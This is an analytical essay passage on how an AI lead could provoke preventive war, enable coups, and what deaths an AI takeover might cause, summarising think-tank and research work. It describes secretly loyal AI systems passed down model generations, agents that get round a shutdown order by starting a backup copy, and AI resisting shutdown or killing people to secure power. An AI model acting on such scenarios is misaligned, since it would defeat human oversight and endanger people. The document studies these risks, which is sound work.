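Nuclear programmes offer a closer comparison with AI, because a government can watch a rival approach a technology that may change the balance of power. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration considered stopping China's programme by force. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's study of declassified records describes how an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action in July 1963, without success. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, later argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the military balance and that a strike would delay the programme by only a few years.

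In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A strike based on their analysis might therefore have missed the most important target, the uranium enrichment plant.

Governments have been more willing to strike countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. The Osirak attack may have backfired, since Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. Sabotage has also had limited effects. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It did not start a war, but Iran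 soon replaced them.

### Why a lead in AI might invite attack

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first state to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

1. Once AI can do AI research, even a small lead keeps growing.
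2. The leading state uses its AI to develop weapons and cyberattacks that its rivals cannot counter.
3. It can then disarm those rivals at little cost to itself and shut down their AI projects.

A rival that believes all this has a strong reason to act before the second step. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival project that seems close to producing a monopoly, with methods ranging from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres. Rivals would have a second motive, because a state that lost control of its AI could threaten their survival. A government known for keeping its promises might therefore still face sabotage.

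Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat of sabotage will discourage any state from trying to gain a monopoly.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), writing for the American research organisation RAND, are more doubtful that the same danger will lead to war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low, but higher when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would know that the technology worked and could use it in the attack, whereas a state that was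 behind would be risking war over a forecast. If so, the danger would continue after one side had taken the lead, and the leader would be more likely to attack.

The framework that Clark quotes in *Import AI 430* (2025) has four main factors: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect a rapid shift and a lasting first-mover advantage.

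### What a rival would have to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival of the United States might doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to gain one, and that it would use this advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

Suppose the rival thinks the first claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that each of the others has a 50% chance if those before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then one in eight. A strike with a 50% chance of working would lower the danger by one in sixteen, or about 6 percentage points. A rival that considers nuclear war as bad as subjugation should strike only if doing so raises the risk of nuclear war by less than that. If the rival is 90% sure of each claim, the threshold rises to about 36 points. Secret sabotage that carries almost no risk of nuclear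 war could seem worthwhile in either case.

These doubts also make reassurance easier, because an American promise of restraint would only have to reduce the perceived danger enough that an attack no longer seems worthwhile. But Patell and Guest explain why even a sincere promise may not be very convincing. The consequences of breaking it might look trivial beside the gains from a decisive advantage, and a later government might have different aims.

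In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would give one nuclear power a decisive military advantage over another. He argues that an attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying the other side's nuclear weapons in an operation too complex to test realistically. Even against much better missile defences, the other side could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI has no good reason to start a preventive war. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could have the same effect as a justified one.

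Chinese leaders do not seem to believe that a decisive moment is near. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which the use of AI matters as much as the quality of the best models. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the United States build AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. If so, attacking American laboratories would be self-defeating.

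China could also misread American intentions. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

Some of the most open discussion of preventive strikes has come from the United States. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, urges American officials to rehearse a decision to block China's path to AGI, including when and how to act. According to the South China Morning Post, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, said that government agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify measures such as strikes on Chinese data centres. The proposal comes from outside the government, but Chinese officials can read it, and it may affect what they expect from Washington.

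### Would rivals see the shift in time?

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will be able to follow technical progress inside American AI projects, because the projects' security is unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. It also notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore have good information about a project and still fail to see it as a threat. CNAS warns that AGI may emerge gradually and be hard to observe, which would leave no obvious moment to act.

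Poor information can make war either more or less likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that a state can often deter a rival from arming by threatening to attack, if it can see what the rival is doing. Preventive war is more likely when the evidence is unclear, and the attacker may be mistaken, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument about AI, suggesting that a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be more dangerous than its arrival. On this view, faster and more open development could make war less likely. Miles Brundage objects that racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

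Speed would also leave leaders less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted only 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the government would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within a day.

### What a strike could achieve

MAIM depends on states being able to stop a rival's project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that states could do this. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no clear threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack. They also argue that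 each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Mazarr repeats the main objections in a later essay.

Mazarr also criticises the comparison with the Cold War, arguing that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that states will probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats less destabilising. This argument is stronger for covert sabotage than for missile strikes, because sabotage is cheaper and the victim may not know whom to blame.

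Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian forces bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest new sites to become important military targets. But Iran was retaliating during a war, not trying to stop a rival's AI programme. Destroying data centres may also delay a rival only briefly if its researchers survive and copies of its models exist elsewhere.

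A threat to retaliate against the attacker's AI industry may not deter a strike. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for greater damage to the leader's. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy of 2026 therefore puts more weight on making the American AI industry able to survive an attack. Spreading computing power across many protected sites would help, but a rival already considering a strike would have a reason to act before the sites were finished.

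### Chip controls

Governments can also slow a rival without attacking it. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The month before, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Anthropic, an American AI company, argues that Chinese laboratories lag because they lack computing power, and that they have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in tighter rules.

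Chinese companies could use restricted chips in data centres abroad because the controls covered exports of the hardware but not remote access to it. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of copying the abilities of American models by training their own models on the outputs on a large scale. If this is right, limits on chips alone cannot protect all of the American lead.

The export controls show that American officials worry about losing their lead, but they are weak evidence that officials think a permanent shift is near. In April 2025, the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then agreed in July to allow them. That would be a strange decision for leaders who believed that a few months of extra computing power could give China lasting dominance. The controls also resemble a milder form of what Burdette and Demelash consider most likely, which is that the leader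 tries to stop others from catching up.

China has responded with its own economic measures, including export restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earths. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest has also held back international agreement on AI safety.

Economic pressure can still give a declining power a deadline for attacking. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japan had about two years of reserves, and its leaders chose to attack while they could still fuel their fleet. China is in a much stronger position because it makes some of its own AI chips and can keep training models, though more slowly. Its position would be more like Japan's if the United States cut off nearly all of its computing power after Chinese leaders were convinced that a short delay would leave them permanently behind.

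## How AI changes taking and keeping power

A lead in AI could also upset the balance of power inside a country by reducing the number of people a ruler needs. Rulers purge generals because generals command troops, and may hesitate to order massacres because soldiers can refuse. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, some of the reasons for violence during consolidation would disappear, along with some of the restraints on it.

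### The people a ruler needs

Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattacks, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Anyone planning a coup today has to win over soldiers. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An automated army would be loyal to those institutions only if someone designed it to be.

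Governments might automate their armies without anyone planning a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders in an arms race will conclude that faster and cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and that holding back may seem irresponsible. It suggests countries might do best to insist that adversaries keep humans in control of weapons, because humans can disobey. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects smaller wars to create similar pressure for speed and autonomy.

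Plotters could take power while controlling only part of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They may seize a radio station, or gather the senior commanders and announce that all of them support the coup, expecting nobody to object. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated force could be enough if it obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

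### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier.

| Risk factor | Who could best use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | Heads of state and military commanders, or executives inside their own companies | Public and legal opposition |
| AI systems secretly loyal to a person or group | Executives of AI companies, and less easily officials, senior employees or foreign spies | Discovery, possibly years later |
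| Exclusive access to the most powerful AI | Executives, or officials who can demand access | Rivals with similar systems |

Legislators and engineers will probably press for military AI that obeys the law. But a commander-in-chief has a plausible reason to demand that it obey orders, and Davidson doubts that the text of the US Constitution clearly rules out a robot army loyal to the president. It is also hard to specify what law-abiding military AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. A government at war might deploy military AI before anyone had settled that question.

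An AI system with a secret loyalty would work like a human spy. An executive whose AI systems had replaced the company's researchers could tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation could then pass it on until systems with that loyalty reached the army. The executive would risk discovery at every stage, because someone might find traces of the loyalty in the training data, or develop a better test and apply it to an old copy of the model.

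AI companies already have some exclusive access, because they use new models internally for months before releasing them. Those months would matter far more if AI sped up AI research. The three factors also reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Faster shifts, with less time to react

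The commitment problem worsens when power shifts quickly, and AI could make it shift very quickly. In the earlier bargaining model, a rival about to become powerless will fight if (1 − d)p > 1 − δ.

Suppose, as before, that a fight would destroy a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2) and that benefits a year from now are worth 90% as much as benefits today (δ = 0.9). A rival who will be powerless in a year should fight only if their chance of winning (p) is above 12.5%. Below that, a year of generous payments is worth more to them than a fight. If the rival will be powerless in a month, the ruler has only a month to make payments, and the threshold falls to about 1.1%. If the rival will be powerless in a week, the threshold is about 0.25%.

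Rivals should therefore be willing to fight against much worse odds when power shifts faster. But in the model, losing a fight is no worse than being powerless. Rivals who expect to be executed if a revolt fails, but to retire quietly if they don't revolt, would want better odds before fighting.

Rivals also have to notice the shift in time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to people being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day while technology advances at its normal speed. Courts and legislatures have procedures that are hard to speed up, and a secret loyalty might give no warning. Very fast shifts may therefore make rivals more willing to fight but less able to. The risk of fighting is probably greatest when the shift is fast but visible, for example if a president announced that robots would replace the capital's garrison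 next month.

### Fewer allies to purge

A ruler who took power with few accomplices would have few dangerous allies to remove. Potential accomplices might foresee that AI will make them unnecessary. Generals who expect the leader to replace them with machines after the coup have little reason to help, and no reason to believe a promise to keep them. This commitment problem could prevent some plots, but it wouldn't stop a leader who doesn't need generals.

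Partial automation could put a ruler's allies at greater risk than full automation. Goldring and Matthews argue that rulers keep dangerous allies who are also useful. If machines took over officers' work while the officers still commanded human troops, the officers would become less useful to the ruler before they became less dangerous.

Sudduth's model of purges gives a similar result. In the earlier example, elites whose chance of a successful coup was 0.2, and who expected it to recover to 0.5, would tolerate a purge of size 1.5. If new AI systems temporarily cut their present chance to 0.05, they would tolerate a purge of size 9. But if automation kept their chance at 0.05 permanently, the ruler would gain nothing from a purge.

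A ruler can replace officials without killing them. But the few people who still mattered might be in more danger, because each would know more. An engineer who had helped to install a secret loyalty in an AI system could expose it, and the ruler would have a strong reason to prevent that.

### Surveillance instead of killing

AI could make preventive repression easier and open killing less necessary. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studies six AI systems that governments, police forces and armies have used. One is Sfera, a facial recognition system that Moscow introduced for metro payments. By 2022, the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Shortly before major holidays, they also arrested past protesters to stop them from protesting again.

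In Kalyvas's theory, armed groups kill selectively only where informers feel safe enough to talk. AI could use camera footage to help a new ruler find opponents in places the ruler does not yet control, where informers may fear retaliation. Whether this reduces killing depends on how accurate the information is and how much the ruler cares about mistakes.

Two of the six systems show that accuracy may matter little. A policing platform in Xinjiang, in western China, collects biometric, medical and location data about Uyghurs, but the authorities use simple rules to decide whom to detain, and have detained people on a massive scale. Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended targets in Gaza, had an error rate of about 10%. According to investigative reports, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each target, checking that the person was a man. Kikuta and colleagues' model predicts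 that an armed group will behave this way when it loses little by punishing the wrong people.

Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression but not for features that might limit it, which they left to future research. Their study therefore can't show whether surveillance reduces deaths overall.

### Forces that obey whoever controls them

Machines loyal to one person would not change sides when ordered to fire on a crowd, so protesters would lose the protection that a soldier's conscience can give. Davidson expects that a president with a robot army would usually clear the streets without shooting everyone, because looking legitimate helps a ruler.

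Human rulers also depend on people outside the army. Davidson told AXRP that military rulers in Ghana once returned power to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. The country could not function well without the rest of society's cooperation. Advanced AI could make that cooperation less necessary.

Even an army that never defects could be taken over by someone who gains control of its command system. A ruler who once feared thousands of officers might instead fear the few who could alter that system, such as a technician, a security adviser or the company that built it. Any of them who succeeded could turn the whole force against the ruler at once. The takeover might be bloodless, but it could happen again, so a ruler with a perfectly obedient army might never have secure control. AI systems acting on their own goals could also displace the ruler.

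Automation would weaken some motives for mass killing but not others. Van der Maat argues that leaders kill outsiders partly to separate rivals from their followers. That strategy makes little sense against a rival who has no human followers. An ideological leader would still want to destroy the groups the ideology condemns, and would no longer need thousands of people willing to do the killing. AI could therefore reduce deaths from the struggle for power while making atrocities easier for leaders whose control is already secure.

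### Three paths to power

These changes could combine in at least three ways.

| Path | Conditions that favour it | When violence is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Contested seizure and long consolidation | Several groups have similar AI, and many soldiers are still human | During and after the seizure |
| Quick seizure with little bloodshed | One group has a large lead or controls systems used throughout the army | Later, if at all |
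| Control built up before any open seizure | A leader has legal authority, or a company supplies AI that the state depends on | After control is secure, if at all |

A contested seizure would look most like past takeovers. Plotters who hacked an army's AI systems might gain control of some, disable others and still face human units willing to fight. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) discusses two recent coups that show the limits of controlling information. During Turkey's failed coup in 2016, in which more than 200 people died, the president could still reach the public and dispute the plotters' claim to have won. In Myanmar in 2021, the army seized power through its ordinary chain of command and then used its control of communications to consolidate, but resistance still grew into a civil war.

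A quick seizure would require a much larger advantage. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters make it tell those officers that the coup already has broad support. Many past coups were quick and bloodless, but in Chile a wave of killing followed a quick seizure. A quick AI-enabled coup might avoid a similar aftermath if the new ruler no longer needed to fear the old government's supporters, but a ruler who wanted them dead for other reasons could still kill them.

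In the third path, a leader gains control over the courts, the army and the flow of information while still formally bound by the law. The leader consolidates power first and may never need to seize it openly. If an open seizure does happen, nobody is left who could reverse it, so no consolidation phase follows. The last chance to stop the leader comes before the seizure, perhaps when the leader has not yet hurt anyone.

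### Evidence for gradual control

Venezuela followed the third path without AI. It had been a democracy for decades, but its presidents gradually removed the checks on their power, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. During this process, in 2002, military officers removed President Hugo Chávez for about two days before his supporters restored him. Having better AI than their opponents could help leaders survive such struggles, and loyal AI systems could replace officials who might refuse or report illegal orders.

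Sahoo and Shenk consider this kind of consolidation "probably more plausible" than a coup, because democracies now decline more often through leaders who extend their own powers. Such consolidation also doesn't require AI systems to act together against the government.

Economic change could weaken democratic control too. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable than those funded by taxing their citizens. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which AI companies provide most US tax revenue by 2032 and a council of officials and executives directs AI development. One company's systems filter the information that reaches the council and subtly favour the company. By 2035, executives at that company and one other could openly seize power but do not need to. The scenario illustrates the third path but is not evidence for it.

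Existing surveillance systems offer some evidence that control is hard to reverse once institutions adopt it. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, officials have formally dismantled only one, an Amsterdam system for detecting welfare fraud, after tests found bias. The Israeli army has reportedly stopped using its Lavender system. The other four are still expanding. Features that enable repression, such as links between police systems and other government databases, appeared in both democracies and autocracies. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose these systems partly because enough public information about them was available.

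### How a government could lose control of its computers

Sahoo and Shenk's November 2026 paper shows how harmless-looking decisions could add up to a loss of control. In their model, a government has ordered a high-risk AI system to shut down. Five AI agents, each with narrow permissions, manage the computers that run it. Starting from normal conditions, no agent can restart the system alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can.

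In one case, an agent classifies the system as essential and creates a backup copy that the shutdown order does not cover. A second agent, whose job is to keep essential services running, then starts the copy. Both agents follow their own rules, and neither has to be trying to defeat the order. Officials checking the record would still see the shutdown listed as in force.

The danger also depends on four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. No single power allows a restart, but two of the six pairs do, and so does any combination of three or more. Each office could therefore reasonably approve one power without noticing the danger. A crisis would make this more likely, because the offices would have less time to consult each other.

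Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand for a system they designed, and ran no experiment. The results show that separate reviews can miss a danger, but not that any government has this weakness. Sahoo and Shenk also don't claim that controlling computers amounts to political power. Officials and commanders would still have to decide whether to comply, and someone would need enough force and legitimacy to replace the government.

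### What new cyber capabilities change

Hacking became a more immediate concern in 2026, when Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could strengthen their defences first.

One view is that such models make coups more plausible because a smaller group could disrupt important systems at a decisive moment. Attackers need less expertise, and other developers will probably build similar models soon. But giving defenders early access makes disruption harder. It also leaves a private company to decide which institutions deserve protection, which would give anyone planning a coup a reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

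Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. In Forethought's hacking scenario, armies have already deployed large numbers of fully autonomous weapons, but no army has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines. Until that happens, a cyberattack could help human plotters by confusing their opponents, but it could not give them an army. The new capabilities make a contested seizure of power more plausible than a quick one by a handful of people.

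### Institutions, rivals and physical limits

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached it partly by imagining two necessary steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%. He also wondered whether the estimate should be higher because either a company or the government could attempt a coup. We can infer little from the estimate beyond the fact that he takes the danger seriously.

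One reason for doubt is that powerful groups usually meet resistance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not enough to cause a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either also has to explain why courts, voters and other means of correction would fail. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says that AI may strengthen institutions if it helps officials oversee decisions instead of replacing those officials. For example, a legislature with good AI tools might notice a power grab sooner.

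Companies and governments can also check each other. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" about AI and concentrated power, but the public dispute also shows that the two sides were not acting together. The danger may be greater when a government can force every developer to cooperate, or when one developer becomes too important to challenge.

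Competition between AI developers makes exclusive access harder to keep. 80,000 Hours accepts that rapid AI progress might slow down and let others catch up, or that cheaper ways of improving models might increase the number of leading companies. With at least two comparable developers, an army could use one company's systems to check another's. Competition would not stop a head of state who could order all the army's suppliers to make their systems obedient, so it protects better against a coup by a company than against one by a head of state.

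An executive would have further reasons to hesitate. A company that can build a hidden loyalty into its AI systems has to wonder whether those systems are hiding goals of their own. Davidson also doubts that one general-purpose model will directly control every weapon. Hundreds of specialised systems might control different equipment, and military contractors would review their designs, so keeping a secret loyalty intact across all of them could be extremely difficult.

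Physical limits would slow a takeover by force. Secretly building an army would take factories, materials and energy as well as good designs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts slower progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A leader who gradually takes over existing institutions faces fewer of these limits, because the state has already built the weapons, databases and computers.

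## Deaths in a takeover by AI systems

A person who uses AI to seize power has some reason to keep the population alive, if only to have someone to govern. AI systems that took power in pursuit of their own goals might have no such reason. People could die during the takeover if they or rival AI systems resist it, or afterward because of what the winning systems do once nobody can stop them. No AI system has taken over a country, so every estimate of the deaths is a reasoned guess.

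### Three causes of death

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, separates the possible causes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that seriously defy their developers' intentions, have gained effectively all power on Earth. People could then die for three reasons:

- **Taking and keeping power.** Killing many people might make the takeover more likely to succeed or help the AI systems hold on to power afterwards. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people.
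- **Industrial growth.** Rapid construction of factories and power plants could make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans.
- **Intent.** An AI system might want to kill people or change them drastically, because humans feature so heavily in its training.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
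| Taking and keeping power | Not given | 5% | About 25% |
| Intent | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| All causes | Not given | About 25% | About 50% |

The second row leaves out cases in which industrial growth kills everyone. Extinction here means the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Greenblatt also counts a person as dead if an AI changes them without consent so much that they are effectively a different person. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

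The estimates do not show which phase would be deadlier. If 25% of all people died while the AI systems took and secured power, and industrial growth then killed 30% of the survivors, the second phase would kill 22.5% of the original population. Industrial growth is the likelier cause of extinction, however, contributing 15 percentage points of the estimated 24% chance, compared with five from the struggle for power. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised the chance of near or total extinction from industrial growth to about 25%. If his other estimates stayed the same, the chance of extinction from all causes would rise to about 32%, and a larger share of it would come after the AI systems had secured power.

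### Why an AI might spare people

Greenblatt expects industrial growth to kill everyone if the AI systems have no motive to prevent it. But he thinks a very weak motive could be enough, because moving people into shelters would probably delay growth by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use.

AI systems might spare people because they care slightly about them, or because they hope for a reward from someone else who does, such as an alien civilisation. Greenblatt includes "acausal trade", in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what the other will do. He thinks there is about an 85% chance of at least a weak motive to spare people, and about a 20% chance that a weak motive would fail to save them. The chance that such a motive exists and is enough is therefore roughly 70%. He then lowers the risk slightly,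 because some AI systems might care much more about people or might not want rapid growth.

A weak motive to spare people might not protect them if the AI were very impatient, made a mistake, or had to compete with other AI systems. It would also do little to protect them during the takeover itself, when sparing them might cause the AI to lose.

### Weak or warring AI systems

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its nonprofit board in September 2026, thinks an AI's insecurity is the greater danger. In a reply to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that a very powerful AI could protect itself from people using less than a trillionth of its resources, so it would gain almost nothing by killing them. A weak AI might need to carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no reliable way to stop them from fighting back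 except killing them.

Christiano considers war between AI systems the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to the systems as a group, but it could decide which of them wins. Each might therefore take resources that people need, even if all of them would prefer to leave people alone. Like allies after a coup, the systems may have defeated everyone else but still be in danger from one another.

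*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict, but also suggests that AI could mediate disputes and monitor agreements. If AI systems can make promises they cannot later break, they have much less reason to fight. Soares does not expect a long war in any case, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

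In earlier estimates, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, which implies roughly even odds that most people would die if a takeover happened. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, he writes that if humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence, "most people could die".

### Would a secure AI leave the Earth alone?

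Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill people even if they posed no threat, because it could use the Sun's energy and the living matter on Earth for something else. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so the AI would be safer without them. Killings for this second reason would be part of consolidating power, because people would still be a threat to the AI. One commenter replied that assigning several AI guards to every person would take very few resources.

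Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would need a reason to spare people, even if doing so took very little of its resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to give up that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would still need a reason to pay.

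Christiano and Greenblatt accept this point, so the dispute is about how likely an AI is to have a reason. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they doubt exist. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

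Critics of Greenblatt also question whether slight concern for people would lead an AI to set aside a small share of its resources for them. Someone who likes apples a little but likes peaches much more may buy only peaches. Similarly, an AI might value people but find a better use for all the matter people need. Greenblatt replies that he means concern strong enough to make an AI give up a billionth of what it has. He thinks respect for the wishes of existing beings could produce such concern. His critics see this respect as a human trait that AI systems are unlikely to share.

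### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects either few deaths or extinction. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight desperately, so billions would be unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. They might defeat the AI early. If they failed, the AI would have a reason to exterminate them, and the collapse of armies, hospitals and power grids could make deaths rise suddenly.

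| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny number of survivors under total AI control | 29% |

Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He appears to count only the last two rows as takeovers and to assume that half of all people die in the middle one. If so, the average leaves out any takeover that killed almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the first row, the average would fall to about 70%.

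Levin also argues that an AI that cared enough to take over without killing people would probably care enough to prevent billions of later deaths. But a completely indifferent AI might also have reason to avoid killing people while it was taking over. Greenblatt points to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AI systems gain power gradually. Killing many people early in that story would only have provoked a stronger response.

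Collapse would not necessarily lead to extinction. Scientific American concludes that even an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that people live in many places and may adapt, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to show why nobody could survive. An AI that had already taken over might have little reason to hunt down the last scattered groups unless it feared them or needed their land.

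### While AI still needs people

An AI could also take power before it was able to survive without people. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems depend on people to run power plants and to make chips, which last only about five to seven years. An AI with long-term goals would therefore take a serious risk by killing everyone before it had learned to do this work. It could practise first, but people would probably notice an AI making its own chips more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

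This dependence would protect people only for a time, and perhaps only those with useful skills. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people's bargaining power as coming from what they supply and the harm they can inflict. Both would shrink as robots took over essential work. Like the weakening side in Powell's models, people who saw this coming would have a better chance of winning now than later.

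An AI might expect people to try to shut it down. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace can last if both sides expect it. But once the AI would do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, the only stable outcome is that people try to shut it down and it fights. Expecting a shutdown makes fighting more attractive to the AI. The most dangerous time might therefore come shortly before AI can manage without people.

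### If the takeover were quick and unopposed

A quick victory would remove most of the reasons for killing during the struggle, but not the reasons for killing afterwards.

| Reason for deaths | Main phase | Effect of a quick, unopposed takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts by weaker AI systems | Preparation | Weaker |
| Defeating or deterring human opponents | Seizure and consolidation | Much weaker |
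| War between AI systems | Consolidation | Weaker if one system wins, otherwise little changed |
| Stopping people from building a rival AI | Consolidation | Weaker if the AI can watch everyone |
| Human resistance to industrial growth | Consolidation | Weaker |
| Industrial growth by indifferent AI | Secure control | Stronger, because nobody can interrupt it |
| A wish to kill or change people | Secure control | Stronger, because nobody can prevent it |

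If one powerful AI won without a fight, Christiano's case for mass death would be much weaker. This fits the basic contest model, in which the two sides make the most effort when they are equally matched. Soares's main argument would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on resistance. Levin's reason for doubting that billions could die as a side effect would also be weaker, because it assumes that people can still fight back.

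Sparing people would also be easiest after such a victory, because the AI could do so without risking its power. People's survival would then depend almost entirely on whether the AI had any motive to keep them alive. In a long struggle, even an AI that valued people might kill them to win.

### What human history can contribute

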